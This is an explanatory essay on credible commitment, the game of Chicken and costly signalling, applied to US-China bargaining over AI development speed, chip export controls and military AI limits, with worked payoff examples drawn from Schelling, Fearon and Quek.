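# Credible commitment and reputational signalling in AI arms-race bargaining

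## Rivals in an AI race and the game of Chicken

Governments and companies that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also bargain with one another over how fast to develop it, who may buy the best computer chips, and what AI systems should not be allowed to do. Each side wants the other to give way, and which of them does so depends largely on what each can make the other believe. A government gains nothing by threatening to cut off a vital export if its rival thinks it is bluffing, or by offering a mutual slowdown if its rival expects it to cheat.

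Credible commitment means making threats and promises believable by changing one's own options or incentives in advance. Reputational signalling means making them believable through conduct that others use to predict a side's future behaviour. Economists and strategists developed much of the theory during the Cold War, with nuclear weapons and wage disputes in mind.

### Who bargains, and over what

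The United States and China are the main parties, and the United States is ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a newsletter analysis from December 2026, estimates that China is about six to seven months behind. Companies in both countries have interests of their own. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. They are competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

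The parties disagree openly about how fast to develop AI. In September 2026 the heads of two leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for slower development at the frontier. Politicians in Washington gave them little encouragement. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as saying that with rushed regulation the country "will lose the race to China". In the same article, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says Beijing sees talk of a slowdown as an American bid for dominance. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, summed up the Chinese position at a Hong Kong forum as "Development is paramount."

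Chips are the most concrete subject of the bargaining. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This brings smaller powers into the bargaining, because they host the data centres. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report from the aggregator Head Topics, shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China has leverage through minerals, because it can reinstate the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers that it suspended in November 2025.

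The two governments also discuss limits on how AI is used. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They had already agreed in September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

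### Races and standoffs

In a race, each side builds without needing the other's consent, and the result depends on who arrives first and what goes wrong along the way. Abraham and colleagues model this with two countries that choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. They find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived dangers of haste.

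In a standoff, neither side can get something both want until one gives way, and each hopes the other will tire first. The dispute between the United States and China over chips and minerals was like this in late 2026. Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry vowed countermeasures if the United States enforced its AI chip rule, a day after Washington published it. The rule took effect that same week, but China then held back. It extended the suspension of its own mineral ban, though only until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that Beijing was waiting to see how Washington would enforce the new rules. Both Washington and outside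 observers could interpret this restraint as patience or as the first sign of a bluff.

A race can contain a standoff over who slows down first, and how much the first to slow would lose is disputed. Amodei's call for a slower pace, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, conceded that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. ChinaTalk argues that people overrate this danger. Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American releases, so they would slow somewhat too if the Americans did, and limits on computing power would probably reduce the United States' lead without eliminating it.

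### Players, payoffs and types

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can describe such situations compactly. The players are the sides that choose. A payoff is a number for how much a player likes an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of moves, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own move. An equilibrium is stable in this sense even when its outcome is bad for every player.

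A threat is a statement that one will do something the other side dislikes unless it complies, such as the commerce ministry's warning of 17 November. A promise is a statement that one will do something the other side wants, or refrain from something it fears, usually on some condition. Either is credible when the other side believes it, usually because carrying it out will be in the speaker's interest when the time comes.

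That interest depends on the speaker's type, meaning the private traits that its rival can only estimate, such as how much it values winning or how badly it fears a disaster. Game theorists normally assume that each player fully knows its own type, but this assumption may be too strong. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

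### The game of Chicken

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other on a narrow road. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. In the general game, each side either presses its demand or yields. Each does best by pressing while the other yields, and both do worst if they collide by both pressing. In an AI race, a collision might mean a war or a catastrophe caused by rushed AI.

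Here is the game with numbers, the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China yields | China presses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **United States presses** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The figures are arbitrary, and real rivals would hardly have identical ones. Most of the argument needs only their order.

If the United States expects China to press, it yields, because yielding brings −1 and pressing brings −10. If it expects China to yield, it presses, because pressing brings +1 and yielding brings 0. China reasons the same way. Two combinations are therefore stable, one in which the United States presses and China yields, and one in which China presses and the United States yields. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 0 to +1 by pressing. The payoffs give no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other,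 and each side prefers the one in which it presses and its rival yields.

There is also a third equilibrium, a mixed one, in which each side leaves its move to chance. Let *q* be the probability that China presses. The United States can then expect:

- from pressing: −10*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 − 11*q*
- from yielding: −1*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = −*q*

The United States is willing to mix only when these two payoffs are equal, because otherwise it would always choose the option with the larger one. Setting 1 − 11*q* = −*q* gives *q* = 0.1, and by symmetry the United States must also press 10% of the time. Both sides then yield in 81% of cases, one side or the other wins in 18%, and they collide in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Each side's expected payoff is −0.1, which comes entirely from the collisions, because each side wins as often as it loses and those payoffs cancel.

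Both sides could do better, with an expected payoff of 0 each, by tossing a coin to decide who yields, if they could trust each other to obey the result. If a collision costs each side −1,000 instead of −10, the same calculation has each side pressing once in a thousand times, so they collide once in a million. This low risk depends on each side judging the other correctly. If two governments each feel sure the other will yield, both will press and they will collide, however bad the collision would be.

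Governments need not choose at random to produce this pattern. The game theorist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that it can also arise when each side is unsure of the other's payoffs. Suppose one government in ten values winning at slightly more than 1, and the rest value it at slightly less. Against a rival that presses 10% of the time, the governments that value winning more do better by pressing, and the rest do better by yielding. Each government then makes a definite choice, but its rival still faces a 10% chance of meeting one that presses. On this reading, the 10% measures uncertainty about a government's type, which is why governments put so much bargaining effort into shaping their rivals' estimates of it.

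### Two neighbouring games

Two other games appear often in writing about arms races. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too.

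The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses four letters for the payoffs, and the same letters apply to all three games. In terms of pressing and yielding, *T* ("temptation") is the payoff for pressing when the other side yields, *R* ("reward") is the payoff when both yield, *P* ("punishment") is the payoff when both press, and *S* ("sucker") is the payoff for yielding when the other side presses.

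| Game | Payoffs, best to worst | Equilibria without chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | *T* > *R* > *S* > *P* | One side presses, the other yields |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* | Both press |
| Stag Hunt | *R* > *T* > *P* > *S* | Both yield, or both press |

Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in how each side ranks its two worst outcomes. In Chicken, a side would rather give in than collide, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would rather collide. In a remark quoted by CBS News, Senator Ted Cruz told reporters and voters that if killer robots are coming, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". Taken at face value, that preference is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Analysts disagree about which game the AI race is.

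Threats and promises serve different purposes in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does not need to threaten to press ahead, because its rival already expects it to. But neither player can believe the other's promise to hold back, because each does better by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own. Such a promise is credible only if an outside penalty, or the prospect of many more rounds in which to punish cheating, gives each player a reason to keep it.

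In a Stag Hunt, a promise to hold back is much easier to keep, because a side that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a nuclear example: each side gets 0 if both refrain from striking and −4 if both strike, while if only one strikes, it gets −2 because of retaliation and the other gets −5. With these payoffs, a government does better to refrain if it thinks the chance of an attack is below two-thirds. The hard part is verification and assurance, which the essay also says of an agreement on AI. Threats can do harm here, because a frightened rival that expects an attack may strike.

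In Chicken, the threat matters most. If China believes that the United States will press whatever China does, China's best reply is to yield, and the United States gets its preferred outcome. A bare promise to yield encourages the other side to press.

### Why believe a threat to collide?

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, an economist's study of how people win concessions, Schelling (1956) describes two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. He argues that the driver who backs up does so because he thinks the other will not. But the other driver's refusal depends on what he expects the first to do, which depends in turn on what he thinks the first expects of him, so neither can end the chain of guesses by reasoning alone.

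A declaration alone does not make a threat to press credible. Suppose China declares that it will press whatever the United States does, and the United States presses anyway. China can then yield and take −1, or carry out its threat and take −10. Carrying out the threat would leave it nine points worse off, and American officials know this. They should therefore ignore the declaration and press. Chinese officials have the same reason to ignore an American declaration. Making the collision worse does not make the threat more credible, because the collision would hurt the side that made the threat as badly as the other side.

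## Commitment devices

A driver in a game of Chicken can make his threat believable by throwing his steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches. He no longer has to convince anyone that he would choose a collision, because he can no longer steer. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) built a theory of bargaining around such moves, arguing that a side can gain by limiting its own freedom to choose. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quoted his original wording of the idea: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

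Game theorists of the 1950s mostly assumed that players could make binding agreements. Myerson (2009) writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Harsanyi and his co-author Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make a firm commitment.

In the running example, suppose the United States makes itself unable to yield, and China knows it. China now chooses between −1 for yielding and −10 for pressing, so it yields. The United States gets +1, compared with an expected −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. China's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to −1, but nobody collides. Losing an option helps the United States because China's choice depends on what China expects the United States to do. It would never help someone whose results depended only on their own choices.

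A side can also bind itself by attaching a penalty to yielding. If China presses, yielding is nine points better for the United States than colliding, so the penalty must exceed nine. With a penalty of five, the United States would get −6 from yielding and −10 from colliding, so it would still yield. Schelling notes of a similar game that a side that sets the penalty too low only imposes a loss on itself.

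### What a commitment needs to work

Collins writes in *Strategic moves and commitment* that the other side must be able to observe the commitment and that nobody must be able to reverse it. Schelling's examples suggest that the commitment must also come before the other side commits itself, and that the other side must still be able to yield.

Throwing away the steering wheel is worthless as a commitment if the driver keeps a spare. When China presses, the United States can refit the wheel, and it yields because −1 is better than −10. A penalty owed to someone else can also fail as a commitment, because that person can waive it. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants it for $16,000. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000, so any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, and he shows the seller the contract. The seller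 seems forced to accept $16,000. But she can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, adding that otherwise she will sell for $16,000 and he will collect nothing. He does better to take the money.

Now suppose the United States has bound itself to always press, but China does not know it. China still presses 10% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. The American payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, the same as before. A hidden commitment therefore gains the United States nothing and raises the chance of a collision from 1% to 10%. Governments do miss each other's signals. Schelling recounts in *The Art of Commitment* that in 1950 China seriously tried to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American troops occupy all of North Korea. The Americans either missed the message or did not believe it, and kept advancing.

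Timing matters because a commitment gives a side the equivalent of the first move. If China has already bound itself to press, the United States can no longer win, and binding itself to press as well would turn its loss of 1 into a loss of 10. If both sides bind themselves at once, each also loses 10. A side that expects a threat therefore has reason to commit before the threat arrives. Schelling gives the example of a police officer who, before speaking to a driver, writes the car's licence number on a numbered ticket that he cannot erase, so any threat the driver makes comes too late.

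The other side must also have a way out. Schelling cites the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to deter an attack. When he had to attack a hill himself, he left the defenders an escape route. The other side must also prefer the way out to a collision. If China's payoff for yielding were −12 instead of −1, it would press even against an opponent that could not back down, and both sides would get −10. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a rival always prefers a collision to yielding. A government therefore has to be confident that its rival is playing Chicken before making an irreversible commitment.

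### Threats and the promises they need

Throwing away the wheel is an unconditional commitment, because the United States will then press no matter what China does. A threat commits a side to do Y if the other side does X. Schelling reserves the word "threat" for cases in which the side making it would rather not do Y when the time comes. Someone who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, since she would want to call them anyway, but if she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat. The threatened act need not hurt the target more than it hurts the side that carries it out. The threat of an export ban could work even if the ban would cost American chipmakers more than their Chinese customers, provided that China believed the United States would impose it.

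A threat must also come with a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters an intruder only if he believes that the speaker won't shoot if he stops. Schelling illustrates the problem with a small game, which the table below relabels. The United States demands that China halt an AI project. China moves first, and the United States then decides whether to punish it. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

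| | China defies | China complies |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds off** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **United States punishes** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without any commitment, China defies because it knows that the United States would then rather hold off (2) than punish (1), which leaves China with 5. If the United States binds itself only to punish defiance, China still defies. It gets 1 by defying but 0 by complying, because the United States does best of all by punishing a rival that has already complied. China complies only if the United States also binds itself to hold off in return, which raises China's payoff from complying to 4. The United States then gets 4 instead of the 5 it would get by punishing a compliant China.

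Threats may often fail because their targets expect to be punished even if they comply. Pauly argues this in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of coercive demands in international politics, which puts the success rate of strong states at only a third. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more credible also make it harder to assure the target that compliance will prevent punishment. His evidence comes from efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, presents the bargaining with Iran as a case in which assurance was effective. Four nuclear cases are a weak basis for predictions about AI, but the dispute over chips shows the same dilemma. If the United States makes its export controls harder to remove, China has less reason to think that any concession would remove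 them.

The difficulty also depends on what a side demands. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop a rival from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make it act. A deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely, and each day without incident confirms the assurance that the rival won't be punished if it complies. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the target has to comply before it can find out whether more demands will follow. Asking China not to build a certain kind of system would be deterrence, while asking it to shut down one it is already building would be compellence and probably harder.

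Vague threats are weak because they are easy to back out of. If the United States threatened to retaliate against a rival's "dangerous" AI, both governments would later have an interest in deciding that the system was not dangerous. Schelling recommends tying a threat to visible acts even when the line is arbitrary, for example by punishing people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. In AI the equivalent might be a limit on the number of chips in one data centre. He also recommends splitting a large threat into a series of small ones, so that a side can show it will carry them out by responding to the first few violations.

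### Devices and their AI counterparts

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts the ways of making a commitment credible into reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Most real devices do more than one of these, and a later decision can undo some devices much more easily than others.

**Burned bridges.** An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an advancing enemy has to expect a fight. Schelling gives the example of the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, who moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island from which they could hardly have escaped under fire. He therefore had to defend it, and the United States probably had to help him.

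Spending on data centres commits a country to a strategy only to the extent that yielding would waste the investment. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might bind themselves, mentions companies that tie themselves to a strategy through irreversible investment. But money that is gone whatever happens does not change the choice. If the United States has sunk 3 points into data centres, it gets −4 by yielding to a rival that presses and −13 by colliding, so yielding is still nine points better. A country that agreed to stop training larger models could use much of the same equipment to run the models it already had, so yielding might waste only part of the investment.

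A developer might sign a contract with penalties, such as an agreement to pay for electricity and chips for ten years whether it uses them or not. This makes slowing down more expensive, but the supplier can accept a settlement, and a government that wanted a slowdown could fund the settlement. If the supplier is in the same country, the payment only moves money between domestic accounts, so the contract binds the company more than the nation.

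Contracts also work better for promises than for threats. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages.

**Law.** A negotiator whose legislature has barred him from making concessions can truthfully say that he has none to offer. Schelling observes that this gives the American executive a firm position when Congress clearly will not change the law in time. Some governments have tried to protect such commitments against their own later decisions. Schelling reports in *The Art of Commitment* that a 1949 Norwegian directive told officers to mobilise if the country was attacked, with or without orders, and to treat any government order to stop as false.

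A statute forbidding chip exports to China would bind a president more tightly than a Commerce Department rule, which the department can amend or suspend. Congress could still repeal the statute, and if the statute allowed the president to grant exemptions, China would press for one. But repeal takes time and votes, so a statute without exemptions could hold through a single round of negotiations. Although it would strengthen the threat to withhold chips, it would also prevent the president from offering to resume sales in return for Chinese restraint, a promise the threat needs to be effective.

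**Delegation.** A side can hand the decision to an agent who would carry out a threat that the side itself would abandon. Schelling mentions proposals to make nuclear weapons available to German troops, on the grounds that Germans would be less reluctant than Americans to use them. In an AI race, a government might give control of export licences to an agency whose leaders oppose all sales to the rival. The commitment holds only while the agency keeps its authority, and a president who can dismiss or overrule its head can still back down.

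The agent could also be an AI system, perhaps one that retaliates automatically. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* casts doubt on delegating to a system as complex as its principal, because its intentions may be as hard for a rival to verify as the principal's. The essay suggests training an agent for a single negotiation, through a process the other side can inspect, but adds that enforcing the bargain afterwards would probably still require a more capable system.

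**Tripwire forces.** The garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop the Soviet army. Schelling asks what 7,000 American troops could do there and answers, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war. The Soviet Union never attacked the garrison, though that alone does not prove that the tripwire deterred it. The commitment was limited to what the troops physically occupied. When the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments interpreted their obligation to the city as a whole in a way that did not require force.

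American-owned data centres with American staff in a third country could serve as tripwires against a military attack. They would do little against theft of the models inside or a slow loss of access to electricity, because neither would cause enough outrage to force a government to respond. Removing the staff would also be much easier than evacuating a garrison under fire.

A government could commit itself to a race by announcing that it will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, whatever its rivals do. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended something close to this, a programme like the Manhattan Project devoted to acquiring AGI (Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). If the race is a game of Chicken, such an announcement by the US would be meant to make China give up.

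Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project to build superintelligence first might provoke China to attack. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. If China shares that assumption, it would expect yielding to end its security for good, and a limited strike on American data centres or chip factories may look less dangerous. China would also find American assurances hard to believe, since some American advocates of the project openly want lasting military superiority.

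The argument depends on both governments expecting a sudden and overwhelming advantage, which Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument. If China expected a smaller advantage, it could accept falling behind, but the United States would also gain less by winning. Secrecy would offer some protection against a strike, if a project that large could be kept secret at all, but a rival would not yield to a project it did not know about.

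A declaration is also easy to reverse. A later president could cancel the programme or Congress could stop funding it, and the main obstacle to either would be the political damage from breaking a public pledge. China might find the announcement alarming enough to justify an attack and still doubt that the United States would finish the project.

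## Costly signals

A government that would rather fight than yield only needs to convince its rival of that preference, without binding itself to fight. But a government that would back down also has reason to claim the same resolve, and because it loses nothing by making the claim, the rival learns little from it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an action that reveals a side's type because other types would lose too much by copying it.

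### Spence's job market

The standard model of costly signals comes from economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can tell good applicants from bad ones when they can observe education but not ability. In his example, education doesn't affect productivity. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2, counting effort as well as money.

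Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody then has a reason to choose any amount except 0 or *y\**.

- A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, and so stays out if *y\** is above 1.
- A more productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, and so studies if *y\** is below 2.

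Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly and confirms employers' beliefs about education. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types reveal themselves by acting differently. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so an observer learns nothing about their types from their actions. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers could not use it to tell them apart.

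Signalling can leave everyone worse off. If a fifth of the workers are less productive and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average, 1.8. With an education threshold of 1.5, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones keep 1.25 after paying for their education.

### Paying to show resolve

In a dispute between states, a signal may cost a resolved state and an irresolute one the same amount, but the resolved state wants to win more. Suppose the resolved state values the prize at 10 and the irresolute one values it at 3. Either gets 0 if it gives up the prize, and the irresolute state would give it up rather than fight. The rival doesn't know which type it faces, but it will yield if it is convinced that the state is resolved. Before the rival decides, the state can hold a military exercise at an unrecoverable cost of 4.

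Suppose that making a rival yield is worth 10 to a resolved state and 3 to an irresolute one, and that holding an exercise costs 4. If the exercise makes the rival yield, the resolved state ends up with 6 and the irresolute one with −1. Only the resolved state holds the exercise, so the rival is right to be convinced. If the exercise cost 2 instead, they would end up with 8 and 1, so both would hold it and the rival would learn nothing. The exercise separates the two types only if it costs more than 3 and less than 10, and the resolved state does best when the cost is just above 3.

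Even a suitable signal may go unused. The textbook chapter *Signalling* describes an education game that can have either a separating equilibrium or a pooling equilibrium in which nobody studies. Similarly, if the rival in a dispute dismisses all military exercises as routine, even a resolved state has no reason to spend 4 on one.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to signal. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilisation, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they suffer only if they fail to follow through. A leader who threatens war in public and then backs down, for example, may lose support at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. Martin's *International Institutions* (2010) credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between signalling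 and commitment, which earlier writers had often confused. A pure sunk cost only reveals what a leader already wanted, whereas tying hands changes what the leader will want to do later.

Suppose a government's payoff from backing down is 0 if it has kept quiet and −4 if it has made a public threat. If its payoff from fighting is −3, it would back down after keeping quiet but fight after making a threat, because −3 is worse than 0 but better than −4. The threat therefore commits every government whose payoff from fighting is above −4, including those between −4 and 0 that would otherwise have backed down. Spending 4 on a military exercise would not have this effect, because the money is gone whether the government fights or backs down.

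Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. A small example illustrates both results. Suppose China thinks the United States is equally likely to be any of five types, with payoffs from fighting of −9, −6, −3, −1 and +1. If the United States has said nothing, only one type in five would fight. If every type has made a public threat that costs 4 to abandon, three in five would fight, so China has more reason to yield. If China yields, the threat costs the United States nothing, whereas a military exercise costs 4 even when it succeeds.

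But China may press anyway, perhaps because it values the prize highly or has tied its own hands. The United States then fights in three cases out of five instead of one, and in two of those three it fights over something it would originally have given up.

The types with payoffs of −9 and −6 are bluffing, because they would back down if China pressed. If China presses with probability *r*, a bluffer that values the prize at 3 has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *r*) − 4*r*, or 3 − 7*r*, which is positive when *r* is below about 43%. A public threat can thus attract bluffers if the target seldom resists. In Fearon's model, however, leaders can choose how large a cost to create, and none bluffs in equilibrium.

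### Installment and reducible costs

A sender incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, but incurs a tied-hands cost later and only if it backs down. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that there are two other combinations of when a cost is incurred and whether it depends on the sender's later actions.

**Installment costs** are costs the sender must pay later, whatever it does. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend a country, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Quek estimates that maintaining one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. Installment costs are weaker evidence than money already spent, because a rival must guess whether the payments will continue.

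The sender bears **reducible costs** up front but can recover some or all of them by carrying out the threat. Bomb shelters are an example, because a government that builds them loses fewer people if it later goes to war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Just before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a peaceful settlement, he received a report from Soviet intelligence that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. He had also learned that American forces were on high alert and that an invasion might be close, so nobody can tell how much the hospital report influenced him.

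Here is the sender's net cost in each case for a signal with an initial cost of 4, assuming a sender who fights fully recovers a reducible cost.

| Kind of cost | Rival yields | Sender fights | Sender backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Installment | 4, later | 4, later | 4, later |
| Tied hands | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Reducible | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Shelters that would reduce a state's losses in a war by 4 points commit the same types of state to fight as a public threat that would lose the state 4 points if abandoned. Both make fighting 4 points better relative to backing down. Quek suggests that reducible costs, such as shelters, may increase the risk of war less than other military signals do, but in this simple case the same types would fight with either signal.

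Quek also tested how people judge these signals. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a story in which Country X threatens war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat. These were the average ratings.

| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
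|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when the cost was reducible. A high cost did so for sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs, but the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 for installment costs could be due to chance. At the highest cost, reducible and tied-hands signals were about equally believable. Comparing the rows calls for caution, partly because the threats in the first column all cost nothing, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have changed ratings more than the highest cost did for three of the four kinds of cost.

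In Quek's earlier experiments with a signalling game, players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But their opponents were just as likely to back down without the signal as with it. A signal can distinguish players with high resolve from those with low resolve and still fail because the other side doesn't draw the right conclusion.

### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

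Tying hands with public threats works only if audience costs are real and foreign governments know about them. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to quit. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. A leader who keeps escalating therefore gives increasingly strong evidence of resolve. If one side becomes locked in first, it wins, but if both become locked in before either learns which is more resolved, they may fight a war that neither would have chosen at the start.

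Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage, because voters can punish their leaders. If so, an American president's public threats against China would be more credible than Chinese threats against the United States. But Quek cites more recent research suggesting that authoritarian leaders can face audience costs too.

Survey experiments offer some support for the theory. The political scientist Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a hypothetical president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the conflict. But a survey cannot show whether that disapproval would affect an election, or whether a foreign government would expect it to.

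*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including the Suez, Iran hostage and Cuban missile crises. It found hardly any and gave several reasons why the mechanism is so rare.

- Leaders prefer to keep their options open. President Eisenhower's administration, for example, promised to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing".
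- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.
- People care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat, so a leader who gives way may pay a price even after keeping quiet.
- Authoritarian governments don't perceive the domestic pressure on democratic leaders in the way the theory requires.

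According to Quek, the historian Marc Trachtenberg similarly found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of about a dozen crises between great powers.

Fearon's defenders reply that if audience costs are high, sensible leaders will avoid threats they might have to abandon, so historians will seldom see a leader punished for backing down. A lack of punished leaders is therefore weak evidence against the theory. Snyder and Borghard's finding about vague threats is harder to answer, because a leader who never makes a clear threat gains little of the credibility that audience costs could provide.

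Threats in disputes over AI are likely to be just as vague. When China's commerce ministry vowed countermeasures against the American chip rule in November 2026, Beijing could still decide what would count as a countermeasure. A threat to punish "dangerous" AI would be similarly open to interpretation, and few voters could judge whether their leader had backed down.

### Costly signals about AI

The first attempt to apply all four kinds of cost to AI appears to be *Decoding Intentions*, which Andrew Imbrie and colleagues wrote in 2023 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET lists these examples:

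| Kind of cost | Examples in AI |
|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, pledges to test models |
| Sunk | Licensing and registration rules, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily |

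Most of these signals would show caution more than a willingness to press. They also may not separate one type from another as clearly as the table suggests. Companies would bear much of the cost of a licensing rule, so the rule may reveal little about how much a government is prepared to sacrifice. A more interpretable model could be useful to a reckless developer as well as a careful one. Public pledges depend on someone being willing to punish the government or company that breaks them.

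In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four kinds of cost to ask how the United States could promise not to abuse an overwhelming lead in AI. They argue that sunk costs would work poorly for this, because an aggressive state would gain more from being trusted than a restrained one would, and so would be at least as willing to bear them. In the military exercise example, by contrast, the sender wanted to be taken for the type that valued success more. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising, but governments have little experience of using them to show restraint.

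Companies also send signals, sometimes without meaning to. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences before other developers had similar models. Holding back a product can be a costly signal of caution if a less cautious company would have sold it. But to judge how costly the decision was, an outsider would need to know how much revenue Anthropic gave up, and how much it gained from its partners and from a reputation for safety.

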